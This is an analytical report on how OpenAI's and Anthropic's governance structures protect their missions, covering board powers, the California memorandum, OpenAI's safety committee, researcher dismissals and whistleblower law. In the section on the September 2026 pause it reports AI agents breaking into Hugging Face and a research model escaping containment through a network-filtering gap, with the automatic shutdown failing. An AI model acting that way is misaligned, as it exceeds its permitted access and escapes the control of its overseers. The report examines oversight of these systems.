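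Poor preparation best explains why the directors found so few allies, and Microsoft's job offer best explains why they could not wait for tempers to cool. If they had shown employees the evidence on the Friday they removed Altman, fewer might have signed the letter. The directors would still have needed several hundred people to accept that four directors, three of them outsiders, could put the mission ahead of the company those people had built.

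### Why this was not a test of a veto over purpose

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their power to fire the chief executive. Nobody had proposed a change to the company's purpose for them to veto. A firing is harder to sustain than a veto, because the board then needs a successor whom staff will follow and a business partner willing to carry on. If a board refuses to amend the charter, the company keeps the same managers and products. The board's failure in 2023 therefore doesn't show that a veto over purpose would have failed. Investors can make a refusal expensive, however, by tying money the company needs to a change of structure, as they did before OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization.

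The settlement changed who could amend the purpose but left its wording the same. If the 2016 voting rules still applied, two of the three new directors could have approved an amendment. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new members lacked their predecessors' safety experience. When asked why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem.

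OpenAI had given one board every power over its purpose, so replacing the directors transferred all of those powers at once. If changing the purpose clause had also required an outside trust's consent, the trust would still have held that veto on 22 November, regardless of who sat on the board.

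## OpenAI's restructuring and the consent now needed to change its mission

Thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Under pressure from two state attorneys general, it adopted a different arrangement, which took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit can now veto changes to the company's mission, but almost everyone who votes on whether to use that veto also sits on the company's board.

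### How the plan changed

Much of the pressure for the plan came from investors. They put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without caps on profit, according to The Fletcher School. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation would "run and control" its operations, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

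Only the nonprofit's directors had a vote on whether it gave up control, so they could have refused. None is known to have opposed the plan, and OpenAI's *Our structure* records that the board approved the final terms unanimously. The resistance came from former employees, charities and state officials.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief opposing the restructuring. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that its leaders had promoted this structure when recruiting staff. Because the former employees were not parties to the case, the judge did not have to consider their arguments.

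Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, published the same month, went to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The signatories argued that the nonprofit pursues its purpose mainly by controlling how OpenAI develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), so directors who gave up control would breach their duty and exceed their powers under the nonprofit's charter. They also warned that those officials would then lose much of their ability to protect the public.

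Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review six months earlier. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired independent lawyers and financial advisers to examine the deal. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Neither attorney general had a vote on the plan, but a lawsuit from either could have delayed it while the investors' money was at risk of turning into debt.

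On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. A week later Not for Private Gain objected that this was not enough, because the new company's directors would no longer have to put the mission first. The group's comparison of the three structures shows that the October terms partly met this objection.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
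|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Managed it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and must approve certain changes |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, with no profits above the caps | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

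State officials probably did more than insiders to bring about this result. Jennings's office credits the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Officials have an interest in praising their own work, but OpenAI also cited its talks with both offices when it announced the reversal. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half, followed by concessions. Former employees contributed legal arguments and publicity, but it is hard to tell how much difference these made because both investigations were under way before the letter appeared.

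OpenAI's leaders may also have had their own reason to let the nonprofit choose the company's directors. Not for Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover by Musk. That could explain the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, but not why OpenAI agreed that directors must disregard profit in safety decisions, since that rule does not protect against a takeover.

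### What OpenAI promised California

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI's nonprofit is dated the day before the restructuring closed. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. OpenAI agreed to the following terms.

| Paragraph | Term |
|---|---|
| 1 | The nonprofit and the company keep their headquarters in California, subject to their directors' legal duties |
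| 2 | The nonprofit controls the company, and alone appoints its directors, for as long as it holds the Class N shares |
| 3 | The company's mission is identical to the nonprofit's |
| 4 | The company publishes the OpenAI Charter |
| 5 and 6 | The nonprofit's directors must advance its mission and charitable purpose |
| 7 | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of act, including a change of mission |
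| 8 to 11 | Company directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and a nonprofit committee can halt the release of a model |
| 12 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others |
| 13 | The company gives the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| 14 to 16 | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and most company directors are independent |
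| 17 and 18 | The company reports publicly on its mission every year, and both organizations meet regularly with the attorney general's office |
| 19 and 20 | The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, and pays for any experts the state hires to review them |
| 21 | Directors who serve on both boards take annual training on their duties |
| 22 to 28 | The state does not object to the deal, a San Francisco court hears disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing |

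Under paragraph 7, the company cannot amend any part of Article III of its charter, which states its mission, without the nonprofit's prior written approval. It also needs approval to sell itself or its material assets, change its corporate governance guidelines, issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors. The same requirement covers any other change to the charter or bylaws that would disproportionately harm the holder of the Class N shares.

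The other shareholders cannot delete this veto without its holder's consent, as with the special share in the invented company with seven directors. The wording may still let OpenAI avoid the veto through a conversion, as The Trade Desk did to avoid its supermajority rule. OpenAI's clause on harm to the Class N holder covers changes "by way of merger or otherwise", but the clause on Article III, as quoted in the memorandum, lacks those words. If OpenAI tried a conversion, the nonprofit could argue that losing its say over the mission harms it as the Class N holder. It would have a strong case, but clearer drafting would have made the argument unnecessary.

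### Who can remove the company's directors

Paragraph 2 gives the nonprofit the "sole power and authority" to appoint company directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them, which other shareholders can also do. Not for Private Gain, citing the company's charter, explains that a two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss a director, although shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's account mentions only that the nonprofit can replace directors at any time.

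When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If every share carries one vote on removal, the shareholders other than the nonprofit would together have 74%, which is enough, but without Microsoft they would fall well short. The nonprofit's share may since have dropped to about 22%, depending on how the company structured a $122 billion fundraising round in March 2026.

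Even a successful vote to remove directors would not let investors change the mission. The nonprofit would choose the replacements, and a director removed from the company's board would keep any seat on the nonprofit's board, which holds the veto. The removal power is better suited to intimidating directors. Investors could remove up to three of the company's nine directors a year for being too cautious, and the others might become less cautious as a result.

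### What the state can do in 21 days

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a new mission for the company, a change of control, or any reduction in the main rights of the Class N shares. The period begins only once the nonprofit has supplied all the material facts.

The attorney general can use the time to ask questions, hire experts, negotiate or go to court. If the office does nothing, the nonprofit may consent on the twenty-second day. The memorandum does not give the office a right of approval like the one it has when a California nonprofit wants to become a business corporation.

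The state could still argue that, in practice, OpenAI needs its agreement to change the mission. Under paragraph 3, the company's mission "will be identical" to the nonprofit's, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's signature. But the same paragraph fixes the nonprofit's mission only "as of the Recapitalization", and the notice rule would make little sense if the company's mission could never change. A judge would probably see notice as the remedy the two sides agreed on, and still let the state sue the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duty to the public.

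A threat to sue carries weight only if officials are willing to act on it, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta has shown that he is. In November 2026, he sued both the nonprofit and the company after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, 21 days may be too short for the state to find out why the company wants a new mission.

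### Giving up the Class N shares

The nonprofit's rights under paragraphs 2 and 7 last only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give up those shares. If the board gave them up, the nonprofit would lose its veto over future changes to the mission, and the company could rewrite Article III through the ordinary procedure.

The memorandum does not list a surrender of the shares among the events that require notice, but a surrender would probably count as a change of control, which does require notice. The directors would also have to explain how giving up control served the mission, and either attorney general could challenge the explanation in court. The founders could have ruled out this route by forbidding the nonprofit to give up the shares, or by requiring an outside body to agree.

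### A mission amendment, step by step

Suppose OpenAI wanted to replace its company's mission with "to build useful AI products". The amendment would go through these steps:

1. The company's board approves the wording and recommends it to shareholders. The board had nine members in September 2026, so five votes would be enough at a full meeting.
2. The nonprofit notifies the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
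3. The officials have at least 21 days to investigate, negotiate or ask a court to intervene.
4. The nonprofit's board votes on whether to give written approval.
5. The company's shareholders vote. By default, the amendment needs a majority of all outstanding votes.
6. The company files the amendment in Delaware.

The nonprofit's mission would then differ from the company's, unless the board also changed the nonprofit's charter. Paragraph 19 does not require notice of that change. California would probably argue that the assets the nonprofit already held, including its shares in the company, remained tied to the old purpose.

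All nine company directors also sat on the nonprofit's board, which apparently had eleven members after a new director joined in September 2026. If an ordinary majority of the nonprofit's board is enough, the same six directors could approve the amendment for the company and then consent to it for the nonprofit, even if the two directors who sat only on the nonprofit's board objected.

Delaware's conditions would add little to this procedure. Jennings attached them to a statement that she did not object to the deal, rather than signing an agreement with OpenAI. They include the same list of acts that need the nonprofit's approval and the same 21 days' notice as California's, according to Not for Private Gain (2026). Only California requires notice before OpenAI moves a headquarters out of the state. Neither attorney general obtained a right to refuse a new mission, but each can act independently,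 so OpenAI would have to satisfy both.

### The same people on both boards

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to help its mission and commercial success advance together and "avoid fragmented governance". The events of 2023 lend this some support, because the directors who fired Altman were poorly informed about the company and had little standing with its staff. People who also direct the company should know more about it.

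But the nonprofit's directors can be well informed without a vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same regular information as the company's directors. OpenAI could give the other nonprofit directors the same access and appoint different people to the company's board.

Someone who serves on both boards has conflicting duties, because a company director balances the mission against shareholders' financial interests in most decisions, while a nonprofit director serves only the mission. Not for Private Gain argued in 2025 that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them "would be effectively meaningless". The same reasoning applies to the nonprofit's veto. The memorandum addresses this conflict through annual training, which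 the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers deliver.

Several directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to prosper. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain counted six of ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported the appointment of David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose banks are also customers. Such ties do not prove that a director would neglect the mission. Altman was the only director who worked for the company, so OpenAI could still say that most of the board was independent. Under the memorandum, the company's board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence.

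The nonprofit now has a very large financial interest in the company's share price. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Some of those rights pay off only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which Not for Private Gain warns could favor speed over caution. A director could sincerely believe that a looser mission would serve humanity, because a more valuable company would give the nonprofit more money for medical research.

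Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial suggests that he already saw the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". As of September 2026 the nonprofit had no chief executive, and OpenAI had not announced any staff to help its directors oversee the company.

Delaware's conditions gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He mentions only the nonprofit's board in the statement. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment meets Delaware's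 condition.

California's wording is less clear. Paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed, so a strict reading would require one of the existing directors to leave the company's board. Either way, the directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board could not veto a new mission by themselves, because they would need six of its eleven seats and appear to have two.

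### Mission statements that need no consent

OpenAI had not amended the company's charter by September 2026. However, Fortune reported in February 2026 that the mission statement in the nonprofit's annual tax filings had changed six times over nine years. In the filing for 2023, OpenAI's mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" and the passage about financial return, leaving only the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

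Paragraph 7 does not cover tax filings, so OpenAI needed nobody's consent for these edits. They are weaker evidence of mission drift than they may look. The new statement matches the purpose in the nonprofit's charter since 2020, as quoted by critics of the restructuring, and that purpose did not contain the word "safely" either. The restructuring also gave the company's directors a specific duty on safety, which a tax filing could not create. Dropping the words about financial return is stronger evidence of drift, because OpenAI had just removed the caps on what investors could earn.

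The OpenAI Charter's status is uncertain. Paragraph 4 obliges the company to publish it and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. These include a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and start assisting it. A lawyer in Delaware's attorney general's office called the document "one of the key concessions that we got", according to the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Not for Private Gain.

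Yet changing the OpenAI Charter is not among the acts that need the nonprofit's approval or the changes that require notice to California. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its address on OpenAI's website and does not specify who may edit it. The company's managers or directors could probably change it on their own. The attorneys general could argue that they had bargained for the text as it stood in October 2025, and a judge might agree, especially if OpenAI had removed the promise to help a rival.

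Not for Private Gain points out that OpenAI would have to put that promise in the company's charter to bind the company fully. The nonprofit could then veto the promise's removal. In September 2026 the promise was still on OpenAI's website, but the company had said little about how it would decide when to stop competing.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned stock listing

Musk's case was decided on timing, so it never tested whether OpenAI had the right to restructure. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the advisory jury took less than two hours in May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed. The verdict form, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), shows that the jurors never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity.

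Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge suggested that he would have difficulty winning, because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Because the dismissal did not decide whether the new structure was legal, the attorneys general could still argue that a later step, such as giving up the Class N shares, breached the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

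OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Selling shares to the public would not require a new mission or end the nonprofit's veto. It would probably reduce the nonprofit's percentage of the company, making it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director. If the listing involved new stock with a vote on directors, the nonprofit would have to approve most kinds in writing.

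A listing would also give small investors a way to enforce the mission. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a shareholder needs a stake of about $17 billion to sue over the balancing duty. After a listing, a $2 million stake would be enough. The OpenAI documents that outsiders most need to see are still private, including the contract that gives the nonprofit's safety committee its approval rights. A listing could make that contract public, because securities rules generally require a company going public to disclose its important contracts.

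## OpenAI's safety committee and safety staff

OpenAI's nonprofit can refuse a change to the company's mission, but neither the safety committee of the nonprofit's board nor the company's safety researchers can block one. Most decisions that affect safety concern which models to train, how to test them and when to release them, and don't involve the charter. The committee can stop a release, and the researchers can object, warn outsiders or resign.

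### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made Altman a member. Altman left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The board set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024. The resolution was still private in November 2025, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish it.

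The restructuring kept the committee inside the nonprofit. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without the power to halt such a release, managers could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed its tests. For example, the committee could hold back a model that scored just below the threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon if the testers had only a week with it.

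The company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security matters. This rule covers everything the committee decides, which suggests that the committee can bring a disputed question under the rule by taking it up. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

These protections are not equally hard to remove.

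| Protection | Where it is written | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety matters | Article III of the company's charter | The company's board and shareholders, with the nonprofit's written approval |
| The committee approves the company's safety decisions | A contract between the nonprofit and the company | The nonprofit and the company, which must promptly send California any material amendment |
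| The committee can halt a release | The 2024 board resolution and the memorandum | The nonprofit's board can probably narrow the power after notifying California, but abolishing it would break the memorandum |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | The memorandum | OpenAI and California's attorney general together |

Only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board. When the restructuring closed, all the members except the chair, Kolter, were directors of the company they oversaw. The nonprofit's board can presumably replace the committee's members, since the memorandum protects the committee's authority but not its members' seats.

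### No known halt

The committee is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. The clearest public example of its work is from September 2024, when OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. OpenAI released the model. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

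A committee that can block a model's release may rarely need to do so, because managers who expect a refusal will fix the model before they present it. A lack of refusals therefore doesn't show whether the committee is effective or approves everything. Not For Private Gain questioned whether part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. It also asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time of each decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. In principle, either attorney general could sue if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they would struggle to prove that motive without such records.

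### The pause of September 2026

In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody ended the run manually until about two and a half hours later.

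OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models until 1 October. It is not publicly known who ordered the pause or whether the safety committee took part. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, attributes the decision only to the company. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. OpenAI was therefore willing to stop, but the pause does not show that anyone could have forced it to.

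The committee might have had difficulty forcing a halt. It oversees model development as well as deployment, and its approval right extends to safety decisions in general, so it could probably have objected to the training run. But the memorandum explicitly provides only for halting a release, and this model had not been released. Directors who meet occasionally are also poorly placed to stop a training run within hours. They could more usefully decide whether work should resume.

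OpenAI has since tightened its own rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that by November a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and that a model had to pass one review before staff could use it and another before release. These are company policies, so management can probably loosen them without asking the nonprofit, unless the committee uses its approval right.

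California's lawsuit of 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state has yet to prove this. A court could uphold its claims without deciding whether the safety committee did its job.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI's safety researchers had learned earlier that a published promise did little to bind the company. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

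Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

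No one inside OpenAI could enforce the promise of computing power, because it was in a blog post rather than in the charter or a contract with the team. Managers decided each request for chips individually. A veto over the purpose clause would not have helped Leike, because OpenAI's mission stayed the same throughout. A contract that reserved a share of computing power for safety research, and entitled the nonprofit to enforce it, might have helped him.

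The departures had some effect. OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after Leike's public criticism, although it did not say the criticism was the reason. The departures also removed the people most likely to object to OpenAI's later decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher on OpenAI's governance team, told Fortune that August that roughly half the staff working on long-term safety of artificial general intelligence had left.

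### Exit agreements that put equity at risk

Many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 could not explain why without risking a large sum. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused anyway, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth.

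After the report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel equity. OpenAI dropped the provision and told former employees that it would not enforce their promises not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual.

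The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. An employee with a million dollars of vested equity had to weigh that sum against whatever good a public warning might do, and might reasonably stay silent. Press exposure led OpenAI to remove the threat within days. This made it much safer for former staff to criticize the company openly, as twelve of them did in a 2025 court brief against the restructuring. Neither the nonprofit's board nor any regulator is known to have objected to the agreements before Vox reported on them.

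### The three dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers by 1 October 2026, the day the training pause ended, but there is no evidence that the two events were connected. The company said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October, it defended the decision again, calling it a response to a "breach of trust". An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not publicly identify any specific violation.

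The researchers answered in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's working norms, though their individual accounts differ.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI said, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR |
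| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the program on safety cases | OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked to have removed |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | Removed sensitive details before sharing material, and believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests |

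Wang acknowledged opening a sensitive email by accident and said she reported it to the executive within minutes. OpenAI's claim about sensitive information is therefore at least partly true of her, although an accident that was promptly reported would usually be a weak reason to fire someone. For Korbak and Balesni, the dispute is about whether the rules were clear when they acted. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies". The researchers replied that nobody had handled an investigation like this one before and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the work.

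Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to keep both private, such as the security of its models or the privacy of the staff involved. But Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons a week after the dismissals became public, so other employees could not tell which conduct to avoid. Korbak and colleagues warned that this would discourage staff from raising concerns or working closely with outside evaluators. That effect is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three decisions.

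Their letter also shows how much the committee depends on staff for information. Korbak had helped trace why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. A committee deciding whether to release such a model would need that analysis. It may not hear of a problem if the people who find it are afraid to report it. The memorandum does not give the committee a say in hiring or firing. The committee could try to treat the dismissal of safety researchers as a safety decision that needs its approval, but OpenAI would probably dispute that.

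### What legal protection staff have

Employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a contract or a specific law forbids it. One such law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. But developing a risky AI model may not break any law. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raised concerns about risk.

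California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees who show that such a report contributed to their dismissal can win in court unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors.

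The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover speaking to the press. It also does not mention private evaluators such as METR, so Korbak's conversations with them would probably not be protected, though any earlier warning to a manager might be.

The act would do little for an employee who objects to a new mission statement, because rewording a charter does not in itself endanger fifty people. The older law might be more useful, since an employee who reasonably believed that the nonprofit's directors would breach their duty by approving the change could report it to the attorney general during the 21-day notice period.

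### Whether a halt or a warning can replace a veto

If OpenAI's company adopted the mission from the earlier example, "to build useful AI products", the Safety and Security Committee could not stop the amendment, although its members could vote against it as directors of the nonprofit. The company's directors would still have to consider only the mission in safety decisions, but that mission would now be to build useful products. The committee could keep halting releases as long as the nonprofit's own purpose stayed the same and its board did not change the committee's powers. The committee's power to halt releases therefore depends on the consent right and cannot replace it.

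The nonprofit's veto over changes to OpenAI's mission is no substitute for halt authority. OpenAI could release a dangerous model, or deny its safety team computing power, without changing its charter, and the veto would not apply.

Staff have the most leverage when they act together. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the pace of frontier AI development. They were a much smaller share of a company that now employs thousands, and OpenAI can replace a few dissenters far more easily than it could have replaced everyone. A single researcher can do more by informing someone who has a vote, such as a nonprofit director deciding whether to approve a new mission, who would otherwise hear mainly from the managers who want it.

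## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

At OpenAI, almost everyone who can veto a change to the mission also sits on the board. Anthropic set up a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to watch over its purpose. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they can elect and remove a majority of its directors. But they have no known veto over the purpose clause, so they can protect it only through the directors they choose.

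### A shareholder with no interest in profit

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public benefit against profit. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said it thought this was not enough, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic expected AI to have very large effects on people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain with it. It wanted some of its directors to answer to a shareholder who would take those people into account.

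An early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. Two years later the company amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the trust holds. The shares let the trust elect directors, but carry almost no right to money and no vote on most shareholder matters.

The trust is a purpose trust, which means its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. Its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Their duty is therefore weaker than that of OpenAI's nonprofit directors, who serve only the mission.

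Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, but the lawyers don't mention either having a right to refuse a candidate.

The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

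### From one director to a majority

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. The right to elect a third was due in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Fundraising went quickly, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch's mid-2024 examination of the charter, estimated that the trust would gain the right to a second seat that July and a third in November.

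Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay: a young company works better with fewer people to consult, and a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes in an untested design.

The board later grew to seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists who held the seats in early October 2026.

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
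| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Investors holding voting preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |

Jay Kreps, a technology executive, resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, leaving a seat empty. The trust had a right to a majority of the board but was not using it, as its appointees made up only three of the six remaining directors. If they had voted one way and the other three directors the other, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

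Even a full set of trust appointees could not decide every matter alone. Earlier versions of the charter, loops found, required approval for certain matters from either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. An unpublished agreement listed those matters. The trust's appointees would have fallen just short of 61%, whether they held three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%).

### What the trust can refuse

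The trust's main power is the right to appoint directors. The trustees cannot dictate how those directors vote, but they can remove one whose judgment they no longer trust.

Some of the rights attached to the Class T shares, which Anthropic calls "protective provisions", only require advance notice. The 2024 charter entitled the trust to five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. Anthropic must also notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable AI model. The trust could use the time to ask its directors to stop the deal, or to replace those directors, but it could not block the deal directly.

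Some press reports describe a stronger power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, credits the trust with authority to block important decisions. That fairly describes what four of the seven directors can do together, but the published accounts of the charter do not show that the trust has a separate consent right over Anthropic's business decisions or its purpose.

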